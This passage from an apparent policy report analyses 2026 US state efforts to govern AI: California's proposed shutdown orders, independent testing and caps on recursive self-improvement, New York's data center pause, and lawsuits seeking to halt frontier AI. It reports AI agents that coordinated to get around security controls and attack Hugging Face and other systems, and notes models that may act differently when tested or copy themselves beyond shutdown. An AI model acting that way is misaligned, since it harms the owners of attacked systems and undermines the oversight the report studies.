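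The result was an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and professors Rob Reich of Stanford, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins. Hadfield has long argued that governments should license private regulators and check their results, an approach similar to SB 813's.

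Two of the December bills would put the report's recommendations into law. AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, by Senator Josh Becker, deals mainly with self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, reads them closely in *RTFB* and finds that they carry out the recommendations and in some places go further.

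### State standards and independent testing

Under SB 53, a company decides which dangers to test for and what counts as a dangerous result. Under the report's proposal, the state would decide. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

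A baseline would close the largest gap in the transparency laws, which let a company comply by promising very little. But it would also require officials to define a safe model, which disclosure was meant to avoid, while experts still disagree about which tests predict dangerous behavior. The legislature could reduce this problem by setting the goal in the statute, such as keeping test agents off outside networks, and leaving the method to an agency that can revise it quickly.

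Testing at several stages would be a significant change from current state laws. The strictest requirement in any of them is Illinois's annual audit, which checks whether a company followed its own framework. A developer can train and release several models between audits. Tests during training can reveal a dangerous ability before the company finishes the model or gives it to its own staff. Tests after release also matter because a model can do more once customers connect it to new tools.

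AB 1 would place "embedded evaluators" with developers. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can walk into the control room. An evaluator who is there every day can notice a skipped test or a disabled monitor that no document would mention. But inspectors who spend years with one company may come to share its view of what is normal, so the commission rotates them.

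The bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, Mowshowitz reports. The 10,000 chips that needed almost four months to reach the old threshold would reach the new one in under 12 days. The change partly addresses Newsom's complaint about smaller models, but the law would still classify models by size, so a small model trained for a dangerous specialty could remain outside it. The report's call for standards that cover all AI companies is broader, but it could burden a startup that builds nothing dangerous unless the standards vary with the risk.

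### Emergency shutdown orders

The report recommends that every developer have a verified protocol for containing its models and shutting them down, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The protocol idea also appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 bill, but the state's power to order a shutdown directly is new. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge first.

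*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) gives two conditions for a shutdown order. The danger from an AI system must be imminent, and the developer must be unable or unwilling to contain it. The state could not issue an order if a test agent broke into a hospital's network but the company switched it off within the hour, or if a model might be dangerous in a year. The power would therefore apply only to rare failures and would not affect ordinary development.

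A developer might fail to contain a model because it refuses to or because it is unable to. A developer that refuses still controls the model and could obey a shutdown order. It might refuse because it thinks the state is exaggerating the danger, or because stopping would cost it a great deal of money. If the developer is unable to contain the model, an order does not change that, and the state would need help from others, such as the cloud company whose machines the model is using. SB 1047's duty for computing clusters was meant for this situation. It is the more dangerous of the two, and a shutdown law that binds only the developer would be less effective in it.

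The legislature also has to decide who signs an order and how a company can challenge it. The Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports under SB 53 and works around the clock, but its experience is mostly with fires, floods and earthquakes. AB 1 would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could supply the technical judgment. Giving the decision to the governor would make one elected official accountable but expose the decision to more political pressure.

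A hearing before the order would often take too long. When the danger is urgent, the Supreme Court has let governments act first and hold the hearing afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal law that required inspectors to halt mining immediately when they found an imminent danger to the public. The mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. An AI statute could work the same way, requiring written findings, a quick appeal and an expiry date unless a court extends the order. Five days would still be a long time for a company whose customers include banks and hospitals, and a wrong order could endanger people who rely on the model. SB 1047 would have made developers plan for such disruption, and officials who can order a shutdown need to plan for it too.

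In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure, according to Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). But the agents ran on computers that OpenAI could turn off, and the attack did not threaten lives, so an official applying the report's standard would probably have had no grounds for a shutdown order once OpenAI acted. The official might not have known about the attack in time, because California concluded that SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported. The shutdown power therefore depends on the report's proposal to expand incident reporting.

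### Caps on recursive self-improvement

The governor's office uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs its successor "without human input." The concern is that each model would build a better one faster than people could test it, until nobody understood or controlled the process. The report calls for power to limit the development and use of these systems, and for companies to disclose more about how far they have automated their research.

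The definition is hard to apply because automation comes in degrees, and a regulator needs something easier to measure. Models already write code and run experiments for the people who develop the next model. If the definition covered only work "without human input," a company could avoid the law by having one employee approve each step, even if that employee understood little of what they approved.

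Under SB 27, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent verifiers would check the figures. The bill would then cap the computing power used to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cap as a share of each company's computing power, which the Office of Emergency Services would adjust every quarter, and reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving labs.

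A cap on the share of computing used for research and development does not by itself limit the amount. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 400,000 for research and development, 500,000 for customers and 100,000 for reducing risks. To meet a 30% cap, it could move 100,000 chips out of research, or it could keep all 400,000 there and buy more chips for customers until it had about 1.33 million in total. If its total then doubled every year, its research computing could double every year too. The state could lower the percentage each quarter in response, but only if it knew how quickly the companies were growing.

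The companies would also have some freedom in how they classified their work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product. An AI agent that writes training code for the developer's own researchers uses computing in much the same way as one that writes code for a paying customer. The verifiers would need records of what the machines were doing, because they could not work that out from total electricity use or the number of chips.

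These problems may explain a split among people who otherwise like the bills. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because he worries about fractional computing caps.

SB 27 also has limits that do not depend on a share, including minimum spending on safety and security. It would also impose a delay before a developer could use a new model for AI research, which would directly slow the feedback loop. If a company needed four months to build each generation, and could not start the next one without the latest model's help, a two-month wait would reduce its pace from three generations a year to two. People would have two extra months to test the model before it influenced its successor. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company could continue its research with the older model.

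Mowshowitz adds that the bill could lead to full "speed limits" on progress and even absolute limits on a model's capabilities, which the government would adjust over time. A limit on capabilities targets the danger most directly, but it depends on tests that measure those capabilities accurately, even in a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The amount of computing used is a worse measure of danger but is much easier to audit.

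### Whether California could carry out the plan

The plan requires the state to understand frontier models well enough to overrule the people who built them. California can't match the pay at leading AI companies, and most of the specialists it needs work for one or have recently left. SB 813 and AB 1405 let the state draw on private organizations instead. This eases the shortage of specialists but creates a conflict of interest if the evaluators hope for contracts or jobs from the companies they examine, so AB 1405's independence standards will be important. The state would still need a few experts on staff, because an official who can't judge an evaluator's warning will tend to either ignore it or approve whatever the evaluator recommends.

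Access is easier to fix by law, and embedded evaluators would give the state much of the access that SB 53 does not. They would also create a security risk, since each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to reach it. A rule like Illinois's, which lets developers insist on security measures, would reduce that risk.

Many of the data centers that train and run Californian companies' models are in other states. But a shutdown order would bind the company, and a California court can punish a company based in the state for disobeying, wherever its servers are. The order would be much harder to enforce against a developer with no staff or business in California. Companies could also move their work to avoid the law, and a court might find that California was regulating commerce in other states.

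A working kill switch is possible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, although critics often doubt that kill switches can work. The company can cancel the model's access credentials, stop the software that runs it and, if necessary, cut the power. Shutting down the model also stops an agent that is working on someone else's website, because the model that chooses the agent's actions runs on the developer's machines. Programs that the agent has already installed elsewhere may keep running until someone finds and removes them.

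Neither the developer nor the state can shut down a model that anyone can download, because they cannot recall the copies. The same is true of a stolen model, and would be true of one that copied itself to outside computers. A shutdown law therefore gives the state the most control over companies that don't release their models, and almost no control over a published model that turns out to be dangerous. This makes testing models before publication more important than being able to shut them down. The report's requirement for verified protocols is useful because a company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may discover during an emergency that an overlooked server is still running the model.

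The report's advisers argue that the lack of oversight is the larger problem. Reich said that a frontier AI company's cafeteria gets more oversight than the models the company designs, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The comparison is fair as a description of the law, but for most of the dangers in the report, AI inspectors do not yet have an equivalent of the food inspector's thermometer and accepted safe temperature. Nick Maduros, who heads the Government Operations Agency, rejected the idea that the state must choose between safety and innovation. A cap on research computing does involve such a choice, because it is meant to slow some research.

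Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for focusing on the most important issues. He later said of the December bills that an enormous amount of work remained. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing authority. Newsroom America based its account on two releases from the governor's office, so its list of reactions includes no opponents and gives little indication of how much opposition the plan faces.

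The bills also have support inside the industry. Speaking for themselves, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backed both bills based on what he had heard of them, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and said he hoped Google would support them. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that in 2027 governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law". His statement endorses the general aim but does not commit Microsoft to a particular bill.

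Another old objection is that strict rules protect the largest companies, because only they can afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that the important restrictions apply only to the frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This reply is convincing for SB 27's caps, which would slow the leaders and let others catch up. It is less convincing for AB 1, since a threshold ten times lower could bring in smaller developers, for which audits and embedded evaluators would cost more relative to their income.

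Mowshowitz says that a year earlier he would have opposed endorsing a bill like SB 27, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects it to take a decade has much less reason to accept the risk of bad regulation, and could reasonably support AB 1 alone.

### Initiative 25-0034A1

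Before the governor acted, a proposed ballot measure offered another way to control the pace of AI development. California lets citizens put a statute to a vote if they gather enough signatures. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the official summary of initiative 25-0034A1, describes a new California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise.

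Companies under the commission's authority would have had to submit a safety plan covering several kinds of harm, including job losses and the loss of human control, and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission could have delayed an expansion even without an emergency, which the report's shutdown order required.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on costs, said the measure applied to companies that did substantial AI research and development in California and met certain tests of scale. In the text published by the California Attorney General, those tests included more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI, training runs above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 employees working on AI. A company also had to have, or be developing, exclusive control of systems above a "Frontier Capability Threshold," the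 level at which they posed a material risk of the listed harms. The commission would have defined that threshold by regulation, using objective and measurable criteria.

This design addressed Newsom's 2024 objection better than AB 1 does because it was based on a system's capabilities as well as its size. It also would have given seven appointees broad discretion to set the threshold and decide which companies had to wait.

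The Attorney General issued the official summary on February 4, 2026, giving the sponsors 180 days to collect about 547,000 valid signatures. The measure had to qualify by late June to appear on the November ballot. It did not become law, and California has no such commission. Two weeks after the election, the governor's office relied on SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 when it described the state's existing safety framework.

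### The December bills and the next governor

On November 23, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation, which he initially wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he left office. This was very difficult because a new legislature took office on December 7, and the state constitution bars action on a bill in a regular session for 30 days after its introduction unless three-quarters of a house votes to waive the wait. A bill introduced on December 7 could not normally advance until January 7, three days after the new governor's term began.

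A special session would have avoided that delay. On December 1, Newsom conceded that his successor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than he was to call one, according to *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost. Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could begin their administrative work before the bills passed. Under such an order, agencies can prepare staff, forms and draft rules, but the legislature must still authorize any shutdown or cap.

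The lawmakers also introduced bills beyond the two main ones. Mowshowitz lists SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium, and SB 13, which he believes builds on AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI bills that day, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control.

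AB 1 and SB 27 start with unusually strong backing. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta also appeared with Becker to announce SB 27. This support improves the bills' chances, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 after it had passed both houses.

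The timing of a cap could matter almost as much as its content. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on January 1, 2028, though a two-thirds vote in each house can make it effective immediately. If Mowshowitz is right that self-improving AI may arrive within a year, a cap on the ordinary schedule could come too late. Congress could also override the cap before it takes effect. According to Newsweek, a draft federal bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

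Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on." In November he promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority." Those are the main subjects of AB 1. He did not list a cap on recursive self-improvement, so SB 27 has a less certain future than the shutdown power.

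## New York's pause on large data centers

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order No. 62, which stopped the state's environmental regulator from issuing many of the permits that a large data center needs. It was the country's first statewide pause on such centers, and it was still in force in early December. The order is meant to protect electricity prices, water and the environment. It restricts the buildings regardless of how their computers are used, whereas California's proposed caps would restrict what AI companies do with their computers.

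### What the order stops

The order covers any data center that uses or could use at least 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity, about the average demand of 40,000 American homes. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), facilities on the same or adjoining sites count together. A developer therefore can't avoid the order by splitting one campus into smaller buildings, though it could build two 40 MW centers in different towns.

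The Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications for "discretionary" permits to build or expand a covered center. Officials can refuse these permits after weighing a project's effects. The department can still process routine registrations, which it grants to anyone who meets fixed conditions. It can also finish work on applications it judged complete before July 14. Towns can still issue their own approvals, such as zoning permits.

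The largest projects will probably need more than routine registrations and local approvals. A 635 MW center proposed near Massena, in far northern New York, would have 316 diesel generators, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). A project like that probably needs a full state air permit, whatever the town decides.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's computing consortium for universities. Davis Polk lists quantum computing and biomedical work as examples of exempt research. The research exemption could cause disputes, because an AI company might argue that a center where it trains experimental models is also a research facility.

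Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final "generic environmental impact statement," a study of a whole class of projects rather than a single one. The department must first take public comments and hold a hearing. New York earlier paused high-volume hydraulic fracturing for natural gas in the same way. The state began a study in 2008, issued no permits while it was under way, and banned the practice when the study ended in 2015.

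While the pause lasts, state agencies have to work on new standards:

- Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had until September 12, 2026 to publish a framework that towns can use when they negotiate with developers over local funds, wages and hiring.
- A working group on grid connections had to form by the same date and report by October 12. It is to apply a "beneficiary pays" principle, under which data centers would bear the cost of the grid upgrades they need.
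- The environmental department has until July 2027 to report on whether the rules for taking water from rivers, lakes and wells need to change for data centers.
- The Department of Public Service must consider a Grid Acceleration Fund, with no set date. Data centers might have to pay into it in advance, support new clean power and contribute to an insurance pool.

None of these tasks ends the pause. The framework is only a guide for local officials, and the department may decide against the fund.

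### Why Hochul acted

In her statement on the order, Hochul said that data center development "threatens to hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources," according to ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul signs executive order pausing new AI data centers* (2026). The impact study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The required topics do not include the dangers of advanced AI, which New York addresses separately in the RAISE Act.

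By May 2026, developers had asked to connect data centers totaling nearly 12,000 MW to New York's grid, with more than 8,000 MW of that requested in 2025. The state's peak summer demand is about 31,000 MW. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so much of the 12,000 MW will probably never be built, but the grid operator still has to study the requests.

The order's power threshold was chosen for the grid and does not fit AI safety very well. If each AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts, a 49 MW center, just too small for the order to cover, could hold about 24,000 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, together they could reach the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in about seven weeks at full speed. Yet the order blocks a 60 MW center that only stores photographs and streams films.

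The aims also determine how the pause can end. A developer that supplied its own clean power, recycled its cooling water and kept its generators quiet would address most of the state's objections, and could then train a model of any capability. But these aims should make the pause easier to defend in court, just as economic reasons helped California defend its ban on new nuclear plants.

### The legislature's stricter bill

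Hochul issued her order 40 days after the legislature had passed a broader measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Advocates had wanted a three-year ban, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), differs from the order in several ways:

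| | Executive order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest center paused | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals paused | Discretionary permits from the environmental department | All new approvals from the environmental department |
| Projects that can continue | Those with applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Those under construction when the act takes effect |
| End of the pause | When the state submits its final impact study | One year after the act takes effect |
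| Deadline for the impact study | None | 18 months after the act takes effect |

The bill's pause would end six months before the impact study was due, so the department could start issuing permits again without the findings that the pause was supposed to provide. Hochul's order avoids that problem by tying the end of the pause to the study, but developers can't know how long they will have to wait.

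Most of the bill consists of permanent rules, which would matter more than the pause. By June 2030, utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge that class the full cost of serving it, including new power lines. Centers of 5 MW or more would need to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. The bill also requires local hearings, American steel and union-level wages for construction. Owners of large centers would pay for heat pumps, solar panels, water protection and other improvements in the towns around them.

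The Senate passed the bill 43 to 17, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. News From The States reported that Hochul, who was running for re-election, had said the choice should be left to municipalities. After she signed her own order instead, the law firm Hodgson Russ predicted in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she would veto the bill by the end of the year.

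Governor Hochul won re-election in November, and NY Renews, a coalition of environmental groups, urged her to sign the bill in *Gov Hochul* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported that the bill had not yet reached her desk on December 2. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally that day. The governor's time limit for acting on a bill starts only when the legislature delivers it, which can be months after the vote.

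The delay has made the bill stricter than it was in June, because its one-year pause would start when Hochul signs it. If she signed it on December 31, 2026, the pause would last until the end of 2027, well beyond the date she has suggested for her own pause. She could also ask for amendments in exchange for her signature, as she did with the RAISE Act.

### Vetoes in Maine and Vermont

Maine nearly paused large data centers before New York did. In April 2026, its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped the state and its towns from issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. A 13-member council would have studied where such centers should go and reported by February 2027, leaving the legislature nine months to write rules before permits resumed.

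Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. In her veto letter (Maine Governor's Office, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed one that exempted a $550 million data center in the town of Jay. The developer planned to reuse the buildings, water supply and electrical connections of a paper mill that closed there in 2023. The governor expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. With 100 permanent jobs, the investment would be $5.5 million per job, but a town that has lost its main employer may care more about the property tax revenue.

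The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, replied that protecting one project put all of Maine's ratepayers at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. The legislature failed to override the veto, so the pause did not take effect. Mills then created a study council by executive order, as the Maine Governor's Office announced in *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

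The project that Mills wanted to save soon stalled anyway. By June 11 it was on hold, and Sentinel Data Centers had reportedly decided not to go ahead (LaFlamme, 2026, *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says*). In July, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) described emails in which a developer had asked for local letters of support to make the veto easier for her. Mills had relied on letters from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. Solicited letters can be sincere, but they are weaker evidence of local opinion than a vote would have been.

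In November the mill's owner applied for new permits (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). A day later the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). More than six months after the veto, none of the permanent jobs existed. The veto had preserved the chance of a project, which is worth something, but much less than $550 million.

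On May 28, Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed H.727, which would have allowed large data centers under strict conditions. The bill is easy to mistake for a moratorium because it appeared in the same months and used the same 20 MW threshold. According to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *H.727 (Vetoed)* (2026), each center would have needed a contract, approved by the state's utility commission, that protected other customers from every cost of serving it. It would have had to pay a minimum charge even if it used less power than planned, and put up collateral in case it closed. It would also have needed a state land-use permit and, in most cases, a cooling system that recirculates its water.

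No developer had proposed a large data center in Vermont, according to the environmental group VNRC in *Preparing Vermont for Data Centers*. Representative Laura Sibilia acknowledged in *Vermont’s Approach to Regulating Data Center Siting* (Sibilia, 2026) that New England's electricity prices made one unlikely, but she thought the state should have rules ready. Governor Scott vetoed H.727. He said existing permits and zoning were enough, and he feared the bill would discourage semiconductor makers and other manufacturers that use a lot of power. The House voted 83 to 52 to override the veto, seven votes short of two-thirds, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*.

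Mills objected to losing a particular investment, while Scott objected to the message a bill would send to potential investors. Scott's objection is harder to answer with evidence, and it applies to targeted rules as much as to a pause.

### Why pauses failed in a dozen other states

By June 8, 2026, 14 states had considered a pause on data centers, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Only Maine's and New York's legislatures had passed one. The other 12 bills had not advanced past introduction. They included a separate Vermont bill, S 205, which was an actual moratorium and would have lasted until 2030. Most of those legislatures had finished their sessions or were about to, although Michigan's and Pennsylvania's meet all year.

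Most bills of any kind fail, often without a vote. Only about one in 14 of the year's state AI bills had become law by July, which makes the failure of 12 pauses less surprising. Several of the pause bills also had features that would have made them hard to pass.

Virginia's bill would have applied to centers as small as 1 MW and lasted until the state had met every request for a grid connection, or until July 2028. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so the bill would have frozen a major local industry. Wisconsin's bill would have prohibited centers from operating until they met certain conditions, so it could have affected centers already running. Bills in Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina would have forbidden local governments to approve data centers, even if those governments wanted the tax revenue.

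Legislators also had easier ways to respond to worried voters. They could regulate electricity contracts or water use without stopping construction, or leave the matter to towns. In Lysander, near Syracuse, more than 350 people came to a town meeting to oppose a 300 MW data center, and the town board unanimously approved a six-month pause. St. Lawrence County, which includes Massena, declined to pass a pause but urged its towns to consider one.

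### Has the order stopped any projects?

The $10 billion figure in the headline of *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), from the real estate publication Bisnow, is the total value of all the data centers proposed in the state, much of it still in early planning. The article supports a weaker claim than its headline, because some of those projects might never have found customers or financing, and others can resume when the pause ends.

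The $10 billion figure also covers much less capacity than developers have asked to connect to the grid. A $2 billion center proposed in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, would use 300 MW. At the same cost per megawatt, $10 billion would pay for 1,500 MW, about an eighth of the capacity requested.

Measuring how much the order has set back development requires comparing each project's progress with what would have happened without it. The Tonawanda center was already on hold in early June, before the order, because of a backlog at the grid operator. If its grid study takes until late 2027 and the pause ends in mid-2027, the order may cause almost no delay. A project that had its grid connection, land and money ready, and lacked only a state permit, would be delayed by the full year. As of early December, there was no reliable count of how many projects were in that position or had moved to another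 state because of the order.

Uncertainty about permits can hurt a project even when something else is the main cause of delay. A lender may refuse to finance a center with no permit date, and a customer may sign a contract elsewhere. Davis Polk advised clients to consider whether they could redesign a project to stay below 50 MW. If many do, the state could end up with more medium-sized centers that the order doesn't cover, and the pause could reduce electricity demand less than it seems likely to.

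New York was never a leading market for data centers, which Bisnow attributes partly to the state's commercial electricity rates, the second highest in North America. Companies already build most of their computing capacity in other states, so a pause in New York has little effect on the pace of AI development and costs the state less than a similar pause would cost Virginia. Maine and Vermont also have small data center industries, which suggests that legislatures pass strict bills most easily where the industry is small. New York may be becoming a larger market, given how many connection requests arrived in 2025.

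### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the pause include NYPIRG, a consumer and environmental group, which called it "prudent to pause to assess what's at stake" and to let the public comment before large centers are built. A state that writes its rules after construction is in a weak position, because it can't easily move a center away from a stressed river or replace 316 generators.

Their other main argument concerns electricity bills. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* warns that customers could pay for power plants built to serve data centers that never open. Utilities recover the cost of new equipment from their customers over many years. If a utility with 500,000 customers spent $300 million on lines and substations for a center, and the developer then canceled the project, each customer would owe an average of $600. Such mistakes would be expensive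 at the scale now proposed. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large centers waiting for grid connections, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, or about 350 MW each.

But a state can protect its ratepayers without stopping construction. Vermont's bill would have done so with minimum payments and collateral. Hochul had told regulators earlier in the year to make data centers pay more for their power or supply their own. Electricity rates can also change after a center opens, and the New York legislature's new rates would apply to existing centers. A pause is therefore easier to justify for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a center's location and water supply, than for the price of its electricity.

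Business groups said the order could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). The developers of a proposed 200 MW center in Ilion, on the site of the former Remington Arms factory, promise more than 274 permanent jobs and 1,000 construction jobs, including jobs from the housing and shops that would accompany the center. The pause puts such jobs at risk, but the experience in Jay is a reason to discount the developers' estimates.

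Industry representatives also worry that companies will take a moratorium as a sign that they are not welcome. New York has spent years trying to attract AI companies and manufacturers with billions of dollars in tax credits and other funding. The order's exemption for manufacturing should protect the largest of these investments, a $100 billion factory complex that the chipmaker Micron is building in central New York. Data centers may soon lose their sales tax exemptions, which Hochul also wants to repeal.

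The argument about local choice is stronger against a statewide pause than against a town's pause, because towns disagree about data centers. Councilors in Oakland, Maine, were interested in recruiting one for the tax revenue (Pritchard, 2026, *Oakland town officials interested in recruiting a data center*), while Lysander's residents packed a meeting to keep one out. Hochul's order doesn't affect local permits, so a town like Lysander can still refuse a center. If a town like Oakland were in New York, it could approve one, but the project would also need a state permit, which no official can issue during the pause.

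## Lawsuits asking courts to halt AI development

A judge can order a company to stop training a model even if no legislature has passed a law about AI. Four advocacy groups asked for such an order on November 12, 2026, when they sued five leading AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Four days later, California sued OpenAI in the same court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Both suits rely on older laws that apply to every kind of business, so they do not depend on the December bills. But the plaintiffs must convince a judge that those laws cover AI development and that an injunction is the right remedy.

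### Injunctions, public nuisance and unfair competition

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. If a company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it. A permanent injunction comes only after the plaintiff wins the case, which can take years. A plaintiff who can't wait that long can ask for a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the trial ends. In California, the judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more if the preliminary decision turned out to be wrong. A very strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other.

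A temporary restraining order is even faster, and lasts only until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked the San Francisco court for one in her *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which was dated April 10 and gave notice of a hearing on April 13.

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that harms health or obstructs the use of property, and so interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, so a judge weighs the harm against the social value of the activity. Typical cases involve smoke or a blocked road. But in 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes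 decades earlier, knowing that it poisoned children. The companies later settled for $305 million.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff use the UCL to enforce almost any other law, including nuisance law. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public. Judges can issue injunctions against companies that break the UCL or are about to.

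Such an injunction can apply to the core of a company's business. In 2020, California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft under the UCL for classifying their drivers as contractors. About three months later, a San Francisco judge ordered the companies to stop doing so, and an appeals court upheld the order. It never took effect, because it was on hold during the appeal and voters then changed the law. The judge could apply a recent statute that defined who was an employee, but no statute defines when an AI company must stop training a model.

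### The advocacy groups' suit against five companies

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok chatbot. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for the plaintiffs.

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta make only one claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence (AI that is broadly as capable as a person). Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use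 of property such as computer systems. Those accusations closely follow the legal definition of a nuisance.

The groups rely on a series of incidents and on statements by the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the incidents at the start. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly."

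It is less clear how much AI development the groups want to stop. Swenson reports that they want the companies to stop developing or deploying new AI models, which could include a small model for filling in tax forms. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) refers more narrowly to advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks." A halt limited to these systems would be easier to defend, but someone would have to decide which models it covered.

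By November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they formally receive a complaint, and plaintiffs often agree to extensions, so the first serious arguments are likely to come in 2027.

### California's suit against OpenAI

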